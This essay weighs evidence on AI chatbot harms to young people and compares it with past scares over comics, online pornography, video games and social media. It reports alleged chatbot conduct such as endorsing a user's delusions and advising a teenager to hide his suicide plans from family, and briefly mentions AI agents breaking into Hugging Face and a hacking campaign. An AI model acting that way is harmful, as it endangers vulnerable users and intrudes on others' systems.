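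In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Despite the headline, the bill still needed the governor's approval. By August, legislators across the country had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots.

State officials have also sued OpenAI, first in Florida in June 2026 and then in eight more states on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight later suits mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. The examples range from encouraging suicide and delusions to giving poor tax advice, and the suits also cite the attack on Hugging Face. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they do not represent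 eight separate investigations.

A state suing over misleading advertising generally doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, but the families' suits do have to deal with causation. A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 of these suits, including the Raines', early in 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Publicity may explain part of that growth, since it encourages families to look through old conversations and call a lawyer.

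### 0.15% of weekly users

OpenAI published the first large figures on how often such conversations happen. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the same month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, which would make that about 1.2 million people a week.

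OpenAI's figure is a rate with a proper denominator, which most claims about AI harm lack. But it counts people whose conversations contain certain signs, not people whom ChatGPT made suicidal or who received a bad answer. OpenAI also warned that its detection system produces false positives, which matter a great deal when the signs are rare. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, they would make up 400,000 of the 1.2 million. The system must also miss some people, and OpenAI did not estimate how many.

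The 1.2 million figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are unusually distressed. In American government surveys, about 5% of adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year. That rate isn't directly comparable with a weekly count of conversations, but it makes 1.2 million out of 800 million people much less surprising.

A list of deaths cannot establish whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide. The World Health Organization estimated 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, or about 9 per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's weekly users died by suicide at that rate, and the chatbot had no effect on any of them, there would still be about 72,000 suicides among them each year, or 1,400 a week. The real figure depends on users' ages and countries. Many of these people would leave chatbot conversations behind, and some of those conversations would be disturbing to read.

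If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide risk by 1%, about 720 more or fewer people would die each year. Neither change would be visible in national death statistics, which vary by more than that for other reasons. The lack of a visible rise in suicides is therefore poor evidence that chatbots are harmless.

How the chatbot responds to these conversations matters more than how many there are. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. It did not publish the starting rate, so outsiders can't calculate how many people still get a bad answer. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, automated grading found that 91% of the new model's answers met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, and found 52% fewer undesirable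 answers. However, the clinicians often disagreed with one another, and they judged only the text of the answers; no one measured whether users were safer.

### Reports of delusions

Other families blame chatbots for feeding delusions. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had had long conversations with ChatGPT, and the lawsuits allege that it endorsed his paranoid beliefs. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal case concerns whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal case to wait for the state case, as Daily Journal (2026) reported.

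OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also reported that, on a set of difficult conversations about mental health, the share of answers meeting its standard rose from 27% to 92% between two versions of GPT-5 released within months of each other. Failure rates are higher on difficult tests than in ordinary use, but such a large change suggests that training can largely stop a model from agreeing with delusions.

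The clinical evidence now goes slightly beyond reports of single patients. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues in Denmark searched the psychiatric records of almost 54,000 patients and found 38, or about 7 in 10,000, whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions. The true share could be much higher, because clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbot use and record the answer. It could also be lower, because a note that a patient discussed a delusion with a chatbot does not establish that the chatbot strengthened it. The study had no comparison group, and it covered psychiatric patients, not chatbot users in general. The records also described patients who used chatbots constructively, such as to understand their symptoms.

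In a study published in 2025, Cathy Fang, Auren Liu and other researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it longer. The trial was also not designed to detect psychosis or suicide, which are too rare to study in a group that size.

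### Telling cause from coincidence

People in distress look for someone to talk to, and chatbots are free and available at any hour. This alone would produce many conversations about suicide, and a link between heavy use and poor mental health, even if chatbots harmed no one. Researchers have the same difficulty interpreting links between teenagers' phone use and their mental health. But a person may also turn to a chatbot because they are already ill and then get worse because of its answers.

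In a single case, a transcript may show who first raised the subject, whether the chatbot supplied something the person did not already have, and whether it discouraged them from seeking help. In Adam's case, the advice against letting his family find out is more telling than the warmth of the surrounding messages, because his family were the people most likely to have stopped him. But the transcript cannot show whether he would have told them without that advice.

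To learn about chatbots in general, researchers need to compare similar people who got different answers. They cannot assign suicidal people to a chatbot that encourages suicide, but they could use the changes that companies make anyway. When OpenAI introduces a safer model to some users before others, it could choose the first group at random and compare later signs of crisis in the two groups. The group with the safer model should fare better if the old answers were doing harm, and about the same if distressed people were merely turning to ChatGPT. Users' health records would be a much better measure than their later messages, since someone who stops writing may have recovered or died.

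### Repairing a product or banning it

The families' lawyers argue that the transcripts are enough to act on. If a chatbot helps a 16-year-old plan his death, they say, the product is defective, whatever its average effect on everyone else. Engineers repair a brake that failed without waiting for national road deaths to rise. OpenAI's own figures support this argument because they show that the company could substantially reduce bad answers within months, with no sign that anyone lost a useful service as a result.

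Opponents of the stricter bills worry that they would hurt people who don't appear in lawsuits. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) warns lawmakers against "moral panic" and against cutting children off from beneficial tools. But Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for regulation, and recommends rules for conversations about suicide. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects even to the milder CHATBOT Act. Mullin (2026) criticises the act in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* for imposing one approach on all parents. If a law requires parents to be notified, a teenager who is in danger at home might lose a confidant.

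There is some evidence of the benefits at stake. In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, Ryan McBain and colleagues found that 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those said it had helped. But these answers are also testimony. Adam Raine, who called ChatGPT his only friend, might have said it helped him too, and the survey could not include young people who had died.

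How much proof lawmakers need depends on what they want to do. The transcripts justify requiring companies to test for dangerous answers, correct them and let outsiders check the results, because people would lose little from such a rule even if chatbots do more good than harm. A ban for all minors would remove good conversations along with bad ones, so its supporters need to know which are more common and what teenagers would do instead. Character.AI stopped minors from talking directly with its chatbots in November 2025, which gives researchers a chance to find out. The company knows who many of those users were, and with their families' consent, researchers could compare their health since then with that of similar teenagers who never used the app.

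## Earlier scares over comic books, online pornography and video games

Critics who call the alarm over chatbots a moral panic often compare it to earlier alarms about children and new media, such as those over comic books, online pornography and violent video games. In each case politicians acted, or tried to, on evidence that nobody had properly checked, and researchers or judges examined it later.

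### One boy who became five

The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham ran a low-cost clinic in Harlem and had testified in court about the harm that segregated schools did to black children. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) he used cases of young patients to argue that comic books led children into delinquency. The book had no citations or bibliography, so readers had to take the cases on trust. *The New York Times* praised it, and the National Education Association made it book of the year.

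A Senate subcommittee held televised hearings on comics that spring, and Wertham testified. The subcommittee did not ask for a federal ban, but publishers saw the danger and adopted a strict code that autumn. The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund's *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013) says the code "all but destroyed" horror, crime and adventure comics. The Fund campaigns for comics, but the code's effects were plain enough. For example, Batman acquired a love interest, Batwoman, to dispel any suggestion of a romance with Robin.

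Wertham joined an alarm over comics that teachers, librarians and juvenile court judges had been raising since the 1940s, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric* counts his argument as one cause among several. Some experts had disagreed, including the Child Study Association, which advised parents and saw benefits in reading comics. Its files at the University of Minnesota Libraries show it moving towards a harder line as the controversy grew. Kuran and Sunstein's theory of reputational pressure would predict such a shift, though the Association may also have genuinely changed its mind.

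The Library of Congress did not open Wertham's papers widely until 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches librarians at the University of Illinois, went there to find the letters from librarians that he had mentioned. She found perhaps a dozen. She also recognised children from the book in his case notes, and their words did not match. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* describes several of the changes:

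- Carlisle, a 15-year-old in counselling for truancy and petty theft, said that a crime comic taught readers how to commit burglaries. In the book, his remarks seem to come from five boys aged 13 to 15. Wertham left out Carlisle's comment that he had learned about robbery from films.
- A 13-year-old in treatment for sexually abusing another boy appears as a devotee of Batman. According to the notes, he preferred *Superman* and war comics, and the other boy had previously assaulted him.
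- Wertham blamed the truancy of Dorothy, aged 13, on her taste for comics. He omitted her reading disability, her gang membership and the fact that she had run away from home. He had never met her, because she was a colleague's patient.

Tilley (2012) concluded in *Seducing the Innocent* that Wertham had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence". She noted in her account for Boing Boing (2013) that some of his evidence was unaltered.

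Her findings debunk many of the cases, but they don't show that comics were harmless. Even accurate cases would not have supported Wertham's conclusion, because market surveys of the time found that more than 90% of American children read comics. If comics had no effect, about nine in ten delinquents would still have read them. Wertham needed to compare delinquents with similar children who were not delinquent, or heavy readers with light ones.

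Tilley published her article in 2012, 58 years after the book. The last big publishers had abandoned the code a year earlier, so her correction came too late to affect it.

### 83.5% of what?

Critics took only days to find the faults in a study of online pornography. Marty Rimm wrote the study, *Marketing Pornography on the Information Superhighway*, as an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, and the *Georgetown Law Journal* published it in the summer of 1995. *Time* obtained it as an exclusive and based a cover story on it.

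On 26 June, as the magazine reached readers, Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa told the Senate that 83.5% of 900,000 images were pornographic and that "these are all on the Internet". The Congressional Record's *Cyberporn* (1995) shows that he repeated the figure for emphasis and stressed that the study came from Carnegie Mellon, not a religious organisation.

Grassley had combined two unrelated numbers. Rimm's team had collected 917,410 items, nearly all of them written descriptions of files on adult bulletin boards, private services that customers dialled into directly, usually for a fee. Most were not part of the internet. The team had chosen these boards because they were sexual, so the share of items that was pornographic would have meant nothing. The 83.5% was the pornographic share of pictures in the Usenet newsgroups (public discussion boards) used for storing images. That narrower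 figure may have been about right, but it didn't measure how much of the internet was pornographic.

*Time* had printed the two numbers in consecutive sentences. On the day of Grassley's speech, Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, posted a warning that most readers would connect them. Donna Hoffman, a marketing professor at Vanderbilt University, told ClariNews (1995) that Grassley's error resulted directly from the cover story. But the article also reported that pornographic image files made up about 3% of Usenet messages and that Usenet made up 11.5% of internet traffic, which should have kept him from making the error.

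Hoffman and her colleague Thomas Novak published a long critique, *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws* (1995). They and other critics multiplied the two percentages and concluded that such material was less than half of 1% of internet traffic (0.03 × 0.115 = 0.35%). This calculation is flawed because the 3% is a share of messages while the 11.5% is a share of data volume, and a picture takes up far more data than a line of text. Wordyard (1995), which was critical of *Time*, conceded that Rimm had a persuasive argument on this point. Rimm put such material at 22% of Usenet by volume, which gives about 2.5% of all traffic. The critics' figure was therefore about seven times too low, and Grassley's was more than 30 times too high.

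### Why nobody caught it first

In *JournoPorn*, Godwin (1995) recalls warning *Time*'s reporter, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, about the study a week before publication. Godwin asked to read it in confidence, but the exclusive deal barred anyone outside the magazine and the law journal from seeing it. Hoffman also objected, based on a summary and her earlier correspondence with Rimm. According to Godwin, Elmer-DeWitt later discounted her criticism because she had not read the study, even though the deal had prevented her from reading it. The journal was unlikely to catch flaws in the study, since law students edit most American law reviews and few of them could judge a survey of computer files.

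Godwin was campaigning against internet censorship at the time, so his account is partisan, but Elmer-DeWitt has since conceded the main point. In *Finding Marty Rimm* (2015), he calls the cover story by far the worst of his career and says he sensed the problem as he wrote but was afraid of losing the cover.

Rimm's research had figured in a policy debate before. According to Elmer-DeWitt, users of the WELL, an early online community, looked into Rimm's past in the summer of 1995. They found that as a schoolboy in Atlantic City he had surveyed 1,120 students and reported that 64% had gambled in the casinos. Casino operators complained that the survey was flawed, but New Jersey's legislature raised the gambling age from 18 to 21. The operators had an interest in dismissing the survey, and nobody seems to have established whether it was flawed.

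### A law that came before the study

Senators James Exon and Slade Gorton introduced the Communications Decency Act in February 1995, too early for Rimm's study to have prompted it. On 14 June, 12 days before Grassley's speech, the Senate voted 84 to 16 for a version that carried a penalty of up to two years in prison for knowingly making "indecent" material available to minors.

Exon's "blue book" probably did more to win that vote. A friend had downloaded some of the rawest images he could find, and Exon put printouts in a blue folder and invited colleagues to look at them on the Senate floor. The printouts proved that such pictures were available, but not how often children came across them. *Time* reported that the bill had seemed dead a few weeks earlier, and that few senators wanted to cast a televised vote that someone could call pro-pornography. Patrick Leahy of Vermont proposed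 studying the matter before legislating, but *From the Senate floor* (Thaler, 1995) reports that the Senate barely discussed his alternative. According to CDT (1995), a digital rights group, the first congressional hearing on the subject took place on 24 July, after the Senate had voted.

Elmer-DeWitt later wrote that Exon and Gorton looked at "a folder of Rimm's findings" and sponsored the bill, but his own 1995 story said the folder held the friend's downloads. He overstated the study's influence when he expressed regret for his part in the affair.

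The study could still have helped the bill pass the House and become law in February 1996. Steven Shapiro of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in an article by Lynne Christensen, said that the scandal "fed into an already existing impulse to control the Internet". That seems fair, since the study gave supporters a number to quote but no vote is known to have depended on it.

In *Reno v. ACLU*, decided on 26 June 1997, the Supreme Court struck down the Act's ban on indecent material. Hoffman had testified as an expert in the lower court. The justices held that the ban would keep adults from speech they had a right to, so they did not need to decide whether Rimm was wrong. They also noted that Congress had made no detailed findings and held no hearings on the special problems the ban raised.

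People still worried about children seeing pornography online after the statistic proved false. In a 2022 survey by Common Sense Media, 73% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had seen it. Exon was right that children would find this material, although the survey doesn't establish how much it harmed them. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages.

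### *Doom* and the school shootings

In April 1999 two students at Columbine High School in Colorado shot dead 12 other students and a teacher. Both had played *Doom*, a game about shooting demons, and President Clinton named it in a radio address days later. He also asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate how companies marketed violent entertainment. The Commission reported in 2000 that companies had marketed 83 of the 118 violent games it examined to children under 17, even though the industry itself had rated those games unsuitable for them. The finding confirmed a complaint about marketing but was not evidence that games had caused a shooting.

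The Secret Service and the Department of Education looked for patterns among 41 attackers in 37 school attacks between 1974 and 2000. Five of them (12%) had shown an interest in violent video games, while 15 (37%) had shown an interest in violence in their own writing. The 12% may be low because realistic games did not exist for much of the period. More recent shooters are very likely to have played video games, but so are their peers. In a 2008 Pew Research Center survey, 97% of Americans aged 12 to 17 played video games of some kind. Having played therefore does little to distinguish shooters from other people their age, and Wertham's cases had the same weakness with comic books.

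The argument resumed in February 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. President Trump said he was hearing more and more people say that violent games were shaping young people's thoughts. In March he met game executives and their critics at the White House, where staff played an 88-second reel of gory scenes. Like Exon's folder, the reel contained only the worst material, and it was not evidence of what players do afterwards. A federal commission on school safety later recommended a review of rating systems and help for parents, but did not recommend a ban.

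### The Supreme Court on California's evidence

A 2005 California law banned the sale or rental of certain violent games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. Courts blocked it before it took effect, and the Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, treated video games as protected speech, like books and films, so California had to show an actual problem that required restricting speech. He wrote that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". The state relied mainly on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few others. Scalia objected that most of the studies found correlations, which could arise if aggressive children prefer violent games. He also objected that the effects were small, such as children making louder noises a few minutes after playing, and that Anderson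 had acknowledged effects of about the same size from violence on television, including cartoons, which California had not restricted.

The last objection is about fairness more than science, because a state can have good reasons to begin with one of two harmful products. The first two are stronger, but they don't amount to a finding that games are safe. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, attached long lists of studies on both sides. He said that judges lacked the expertise to choose between them and would have deferred to the legislature. So the justices disagreed partly about which side should win when the evidence is uncertain, and experiments can't settle that question.

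Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech also affects laws on chatbots. If it is, a state that wants to keep it from minors may have to meet a standard close to the one California failed to meet. If it is a product instead, much weaker evidence may be enough. In 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at an early stage of Megan Garcia's lawsuit, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

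### Aggression is not violent crime

Researchers have since produced better evidence than California had. In 2018 Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull pooled 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive later, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial aggression. The standardised effect was about 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It fell to about 0.08 when the researchers also adjusted for other differences between the young people.

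Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson pooled 28 such studies in 2020 and found a correlation of about 0.06 between gaming and aggression. Squared, that means less than half of 1% of the variation in aggression is associated with gaming. An effect this small could matter if it were real and affected tens of millions of children, but the correlation could also come from something the studies did not measure, such as a violent home.

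Some earlier results may reflect how researchers chose to score them. In a common laboratory test, participants set the loudness and length of an unpleasant noise that they think another person will hear. The psychologist Malte Elson has found more than 150 ways of turning those settings into a score. A researcher who tries several can report the one that shows an effect.

Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein committed to their analysis in advance for a 2019 study of violent video games. They surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, and the same number of parents or carers. The teenagers listed the games they had played recently, the researchers used official age ratings to identify the violent ones, and the carers described the teenagers' behaviour. Time spent on violent games did not predict aggression. Because the survey covered a single point in time, it can't rule out a small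 effect that builds up over years, but it doesn't support a large one.

All these studies measured ordinary aggression, typically through noise settings, answers about losing one's temper, and fights at school. None measured murder, which is far too rare to appear in a sample of a thousand teenagers. A small rise in shoving would not show whether games make anyone more likely to shoot classmates. In 2020 the American Psychological Association accepted a small link between games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but said there was insufficient evidence that games cause violent behaviour.

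Crime statistics are a rough check on whether video games cause violence. The rate of violent crime in the United States fell by almost half between 1993 and 2011, while games became far more popular and more realistic. If games were a major cause of violence, something else must have more than offset their effect. A minor influence could easily go unnoticed in these figures.

### Scares chosen in hindsight

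In *Brown*, Scalia treated video games as the latest in a series of supposed corrupters of youth that included cheap novels, films, radio dramas and comic books. The list is persuasive because the earlier fears now look silly. Justice Samuel Alito agreed, on narrower grounds, that the law should be struck down, but he warned that playing a video game might be very different from anything that came before.

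A list of past false alarms does not help in deciding whether most warnings about new technology are wrong, because the examples were chosen because they were false. If a writer looks through 200 past warnings for the three most embarrassing failures, the writer will find three whether 180 of the warnings were false or only 20. Someone with the opposite aim could just as easily choose three warnings that proved right. The same problem applies to the faded fears behind Orben's cycle. A fair estimate would need a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes.

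These three scares differ more than their reputation suggests. Wertham falsified evidence about comic books, Rimm's statistic on online pornography was misused more than invented, and research on video games found a small effect, far below what politicians had claimed.

The cases are more useful as evidence of how errors persist. Outsiders could find the flaws in Rimm's study as soon as they had a copy, but few people could see Wertham's notes. Several disputes about AI resemble Wertham's case because few people can see the evidence. Anthropic holds the conversations that would show how much of the 2025 hacking campaign Claude carried out, and the full transcripts of Adam Raine's chats are under seal.

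The comparison also fits some fears about AI much better than others. Wertham, Exon and the critics of *Doom* worried about what words and pictures would do to young minds, and people who blame chatbots for delusions have a similar worry. But OpenAI and Hugging Face both found in their own records that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so confirming the intrusion doesn't require settling a question of psychology.

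## Social media and teenage mental health

Researchers still disagree about whether social media has made teenagers mentally ill, but governments have already begun to pass laws about it. Comic books and *Doom*, by contrast, are mostly no longer political issues. Anyone who compares AI with social media is therefore relying on an unsettled case, in which some warnings were false and others had serious evidence behind them.

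### Blue Whale and Momo

In May 2016 the Russian newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* counted 130 child suicides over six months and reported that almost all of the children had belonged to the same online group. It linked at least 80 of the deaths to "Blue Whale", supposedly a game in which an anonymous organiser set a teenager 50 tasks, the last of which was suicide. According to Snopes, Radio Free Europe looked into the deaths and could not definitively link any of them to such groups. The BBC's *Blue Whale* concludes that the game, at least as first reported, does not seem to have existed.

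Even an accurate count of members would not have shown that the group caused the deaths, since teenagers who were already suicidal might have joined to find others who felt the same. Some abuse did occur, and a Russian court jailed a man in 2017 for inciting minors to suicide, but this was much more limited than an organised game with victims around the world.

The story reached the United States anyway, and ATTN:'s *The Truth About the Viral, Reportedly Deadly 'Blue Whale Challenge'* describes how schools and police departments posted warnings on Facebook after reports linked two American teenagers to the game. The warnings may have done some harm. Webwise, an Irish internet safety service, quotes European helpline workers who thought Blue Whale had probably begun as a hoax but feared that people were now using its reputation to push others into self-harm.

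The "Momo challenge" followed in 2018. Strangers using a photograph of a sculpture with bulging eyes were supposedly daring children to hurt themselves. Colombian police said they suspected a link to several suicides but never released any evidence, according to DFRLab's *Momo's Back* (2019). Indian newspapers blamed Momo for five deaths, but local police rejected the link in all five when BOOM's reporters contacted them for *Momo challenge online suicide game or a media hoax*.

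The "Momo challenge" story spread in Britain in February 2019. Full Fact's *The “Momo challenge” is an online hoax fuelled by media coverage* describes how news stories led police to issue advice, which led to more news stories, and schools then emailed parents. The Week's *What is the Momo suicide challenge and is it dangerous* reported that the NSPCC, a children's charity, had more calls about Momo from journalists than from worried parents. MPs also raised the matter. The government replied that charities had no confirmed evidence of a threat to British children, but schools kept sending letters, many of which presented the story as fact, according to The Independent's *Momo ‘challenge’*.

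The police had been reading the same news as everyone else, so this was an availability cascade based on very little evidence. Both challenges, as first reported, count as debunked.

### One in three of whom?

The next claim came from researchers at Facebook (now Meta), which owns Instagram. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave thousands of pages of copied internal documents to a newspaper and to Congress. The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted a slide from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In a more carefully worded slide from March 2020, 32% of girls said Instagram made them feel worse "when they felt bad about their bodies".

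Nobody disputes that the slides are genuine, because the company published them with notes. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* explains that researchers in the 2019 survey asked each user whether they had had any of six problems in the past 30 days, on Instagram or elsewhere. The six were chosen at random from a longer list. Users who said yes to any of them then answered further questions about one of the problems they had reported, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. Fewer than 150 teenage girls, across six countries, answered the questions about body image.

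The slide's "one in three" refers to girls who had already reported a body image problem. If 40% of all girls had such a problem, for example, the figure would be about 13% of all girls. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) reports that 22% of the girls who answered said Instagram made the problem better and 45.5% said it made no difference. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 150 respondents would have a margin of error of more than seven percentage points either way.

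Raychoudhury, then Facebook's head of research, went on to make the opposite mistake when she wrote that the slide showed that Instagram "helps many teens who are struggling", because on 11 of 12 problems more girls chose "better" than "worse". But the company's own notes warn that the survey cannot support causal claims. If girls' own judgments are unreliable evidence that Instagram harmed them, they are also unreliable evidence that it helped.

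The two sides also used different denominators for suicidal thoughts, so both of their figures can be right. The *Journal* reported that, among teenagers who had such thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury answered that this was about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed. One per cent of the 2,605 teenagers in the survey is about 26 people, but if these teenagers were right about the cause, the same share of all Instagram's young users would be a very large number of people.

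### How senators retold the slide

Facebook's researchers dropped the condition before politicians did, in the title of their slide. Senator Richard Blumenthal repeated their wording almost exactly when he said in September 2025 that they had found that "Instagram makes body image issues worse for one in three girls". His statement is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), the record of a hearing on later allegations that Meta had suppressed research on children.

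Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, changed the slide's claim more. Britt (2025) says in *Kids Off Social Media Act* that a third of teenage girls who use Instagram report that it makes them feel worse "but they cannot stop". She broadened a problem with body image to feeling worse in general, and added a compulsion that is not on the slide.

A summary from the office of Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who sponsored the same bill, keeps the condition, quoting the 2020 wording in full. But it also presents the claim that teenagers "blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression" as a conclusion of Meta's research. That finding came from focus groups of 40 teenagers, all of whom were already struggling with problems such as low mood or poor body image.

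Other leaked research had much larger samples. According to Axios' *Senators grill Facebook over Instagram's impact on teens* (2021), Blumenthal cited a December 2020 survey of more than 50,000 Facebook users in which teenagers and women reported more trouble with body image and comparing their appearance on Instagram. This finding is less quotable than "one in three", and it also relied on self-reports.

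### The case made by Haidt and Twenge

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt of New York University and Jean Twenge of San Diego State University make a case against social media that doesn't depend on the leaked slides. They point first to timing. In a federal survey, the share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who had had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2011 to 23% in 2019, as smartphones and social media spread through their schools. Depression rose less among boys, who spent more of their screen time on games, and some other English-speaking countries saw similar trends.

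Haidt and Twenge add that girls who use social media heavily are more likely to be depressed. Haidt puts the correlation for girls at roughly 0.15 to 0.20. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he argues that studies of individuals miss part of the harm. A girl who quits Instagram on her own loses touch with friends who still use it, so she may feel no better, although her whole class would benefit from quitting together.

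The best evidence that social media harms mental health comes from Facebook's early spread. Facebook opened to one American college after another from 2004, so economists could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that did not have it yet. The U.S. Surgeon General's *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023) reports that Facebook's arrival was associated with increases of 9% in depression and 12% in anxiety over earlier levels. This comparison is much better evidence than a correlation between two national trends, because a recession or a frightening news story would have affected both groups of colleges. But the students were adults, and the Facebook they joined had no short videos and, at first, no news feed.

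### The replies

In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Digital technology use was associated with at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with well-being, and eating potatoes had one nearly as strong. Haidt and Twenge object that the analysis combined boys with girls and social media with television, which would hide a harm concentrated among girls on Instagram.

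Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in 2024. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he describes and had found null, small and inconsistent associations. She argued that when studies follow teenagers over time, they often find the reverse relationship, in which young people who already have problems use social media more or differently. She also worried that blaming phones would distract people from other causes of distress, such as poverty and violence. Przybylski and Matti Vuorre compared Facebook's spread across 72 countries with measures of well-being and found no sign of widespread psychological harm.

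The two sides disagree less in their numbers than in their language. Suppose that half of all girls are heavy users of social media, and that 20% of the heavy users and 10% of the others are depressed. Heavy users then have twice the risk of depression, which sounds alarming. The same example also gives a correlation of only about 0.14 between heavy use and depression. Squaring it shows that heavy use "explains" about 2% of the variation in depression, which sounds trivial. The Surgeon General cites a study of 6,595 American adolescents in which those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health. That result is compatible with a small correlation, and it does not show how the same adolescents would have fared with less social media.

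Orben's view is also more qualified than her comparison with potatoes suggests. In later work, she and her colleagues found that heavier use predicted a fall in life satisfaction at certain ages, roughly 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, summarise the wider literature as showing only small associations, but accept that social comparison and inappropriate content could harm young adolescents. A small average association could conceal serious harm to a minority, but researchers would have to identify that minority to show the harm.

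### Four weeks without Facebook

An experiment can distinguish cause from coincidence, as one did for stories sent to lawmakers. In the autumn of 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen American users to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and compared them with users who kept using it. Those who deactivated it gained about an hour a day and reported slightly better well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The Surgeon General's advisory puts the improvement at 25–40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy.

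The participants were adults, and they knew they had quit, so some may have felt better because they expected to. But if Haidt is right that quitting helps less when friends stay on the platform, everyone quitting together could bring a larger benefit. The experiment is evidence that one platform modestly harms adults, but it cannot explain a near doubling of depression among girls.

Schatz's summary goes further, stating that children and teenagers benefit when they reduce or stop social media use for longer than a month. The two trials in the advisory lasted three and four weeks and tested college students and adults. His office may have had other studies in mind.

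### What the Surgeon General concluded

Vivek Murthy, then Surgeon General, issued the advisory in May 2023. He wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to determine whether social media was "sufficiently safe" for children and adolescents. He also listed benefits of social media, such as support for isolated teenagers, and acknowledged that most of the research was correlational and that social media use and poor mental health might each contribute to the other.

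Murthy's wording puts the burden of proof on the companies, as regulators do with a new drug. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court had put it on California, which wanted to restrict violent games. Someone could read the same studies and agree with either position, because the choice depends on which mistake seems worse. Murthy thought children could not wait years for the full answer.

Grieving parents have made the same point in person. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, one speaker said that even if the data showed no harm across the population, "I'm looking at a room full of hundreds of parents who have lost children", as quoted in Science News Explores' *U.S. lawmakers look for ways to protect kids on social media*. Population averages would miss some of these harms, because a teenager's death from a counterfeit pill bought through an app, or after relentless bullying, barely affects a correlation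 between screen time and mood. These deaths are a reason to act against dealers and bullies, but they do not show that ordinary scrolling causes depression.

### Verdicts and bills

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their products had hooked her as a child. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety. Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA* reports Senator Marsha Blackburn's argument that courts can punish past harm, but Congress has to prevent future harm. She and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote KOSA, the Kids Online Safety Act.

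The Los Angeles jurors saw internal documents and heard cross-examination, so the claims before them were checked more thoroughly than most in this dispute. But they had to decide whether the products had contributed to one person's injuries, so their verdict doesn't show how many teenagers have been injured. The New Mexico case provides even less evidence about depression, because it largely concerned sexual exploitation and what Meta had told consumers about it.

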